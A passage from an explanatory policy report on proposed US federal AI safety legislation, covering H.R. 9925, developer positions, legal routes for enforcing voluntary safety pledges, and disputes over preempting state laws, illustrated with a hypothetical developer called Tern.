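Neither bill was close to passing in early December. House leaders sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on July 23, the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. Gottheimer's bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Both bills expire with this Congress on January 3. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects passage to be difficult in the next Congress because legislation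 moves slowly and Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry.

### Where the developers stand on the bills

OpenAI comes closest to backing H.R. 9925. Lehane praised the June draft, and according to Washington Examiner reporting relayed by amuse on X, the company's lobbyists supported provisions of the bill in September. This support falls short of endorsing the whole text. Gottheimer's bill would let the NSA hold up a release, a power OpenAI does not want the government to have.

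Anthropic has asked for a power to block models, so Gottheimer's approach should suit it better. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI says that by November the company had backed only one federal safety bill, an industry draft. If that is right, Anthropic had not endorsed Gottheimer's bill or the other one.

Google, Meta and Microsoft can leave much of their advocacy to trade associations. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council, to which all three belong, among the June draft's supporters. This is weak evidence of what each company wants, since an association can back a draft that some members merely tolerate. xAI has done more to oppose state rules than to support federal ones. It sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court ruled.

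### Enforcing a promise that was voluntary

The government could punish some broken promises under existing laws. The most useful is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers and that the claim mattered to their decisions.

The FTC has often acted against companies it accused of breaking their privacy promises. The first broken promise usually leads only to an order governing the company's conduct, and large fines come if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in a 2011 settlement, then paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the order.

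Suppose Tern tells customers on its website that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, and then skips a model. The FTC would have a good case, because the claim is specific, false and important to a bank choosing a supplier. It would struggle with a promise of "robust internal controls", which is hard to prove false. If Tern made a promise only to the White House, the FTC would also have to show that it misled customers. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, has not obviously deceived anyone who buys its product afterwards.

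Government contracts are a second way to bind developers. If an agency writes a safety promise into a contract and the company breaks that promise, the agency can cancel the contract or sue. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid may owe three times the government's loss. In 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses paid $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in defense contracts. Contracts cover only what the government buys, and agencies don't always want stricter safeguards. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on military use that the company wanted to keep.

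Securities law protects investors from false statements that matter to the price of a company's shares. In 2024 two investment firms paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. A developer that told investors it had an independent safety auditor when it had none would risk similar charges. But courts usually hold that no sensible investor would rely on vague or aspirational language, so developers again face the least legal risk when they break their vaguest pledges.

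The government is not publicly known to have used any of these three laws to enforce a frontier developer's safety pledge. The closest thing may be an FTC inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The commission does not seem to have accused any company of breaking the law since, and the inquiry could end without a case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that is working with the same companies on the White House accord. He may therefore know more than most officials about whether they are keeping it, but he also has a stake in its success.

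### When a federal duty removes a state one

A company can sincerely support a federal safety law and still gain from its removal of state laws. H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" leaves some doubt, because California could argue that its 2025 law is an existing obligation. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set terms for their own purchases. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas.

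H.R. 9925 would preempt state law more narrowly than the June draft, which would have overridden state laws on how companies develop models. But the draft's preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the bill's has no end date.

On the favorable reading, developers are offering a fair trade. Most of the federal duties are stricter than the ones they would replace. Tern would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and its fines would grow daily. H.R. 9925 would also cover a company with little revenue but huge spending, which could escape most of SB 53. States also can't run classified tests. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and those companies would have one set of rules. The Computer & Communications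 Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, estimates that broader preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the association's assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

Critics think H.R. 9925 would replace duties developers already have with ones they might not have to meet. The bill gives developers a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but its preemption clause has no such delay, so California's requirements could lapse months before the federal ones began. Enforcement would then depend heavily on an administration that has opposed most AI regulation. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would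 put their suits on hold, and a lenient federal settlement could end them.

States have also been quicker to act. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI safeguards, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court against other state laws. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, also opposes preemption and called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

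Recent events support the critics' suspicion of preemption, though not necessarily of this bill. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that included no federal safety duties. Amodei called it "too blunt", Biometric Update reports, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

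The White House has also stopped a state bill without relying on a preemption law. A bill from Utah Republican Doug Fiefia would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers, and it passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

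H.R. 9925 offers developers preemption in return for federal duties, so the fairest test of a developer's support is whether it would accept the same duties without preemption. Trahan's revision could soon show this, because its "floor preemption" would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Amodei has said he wants a floor in most areas. OpenAI's blueprint calls for preemption of state laws on the same risks, so OpenAI would have to give up part of what it wants.

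A federal floor would bring its own disputes, because a state law can be stricter than the federal one in some ways and looser in others. Suppose a state gave Tern 24 hours to report an incident, but only if someone had been hurt, while federal law gave it 72 hours to report any loss of control. Tern could argue that the state law was weaker because it covered fewer incidents, while the state could point to its shorter deadline. Unless Congress specified who decides, a court would have to, and Tern would be wise to follow both laws until the court ruled.
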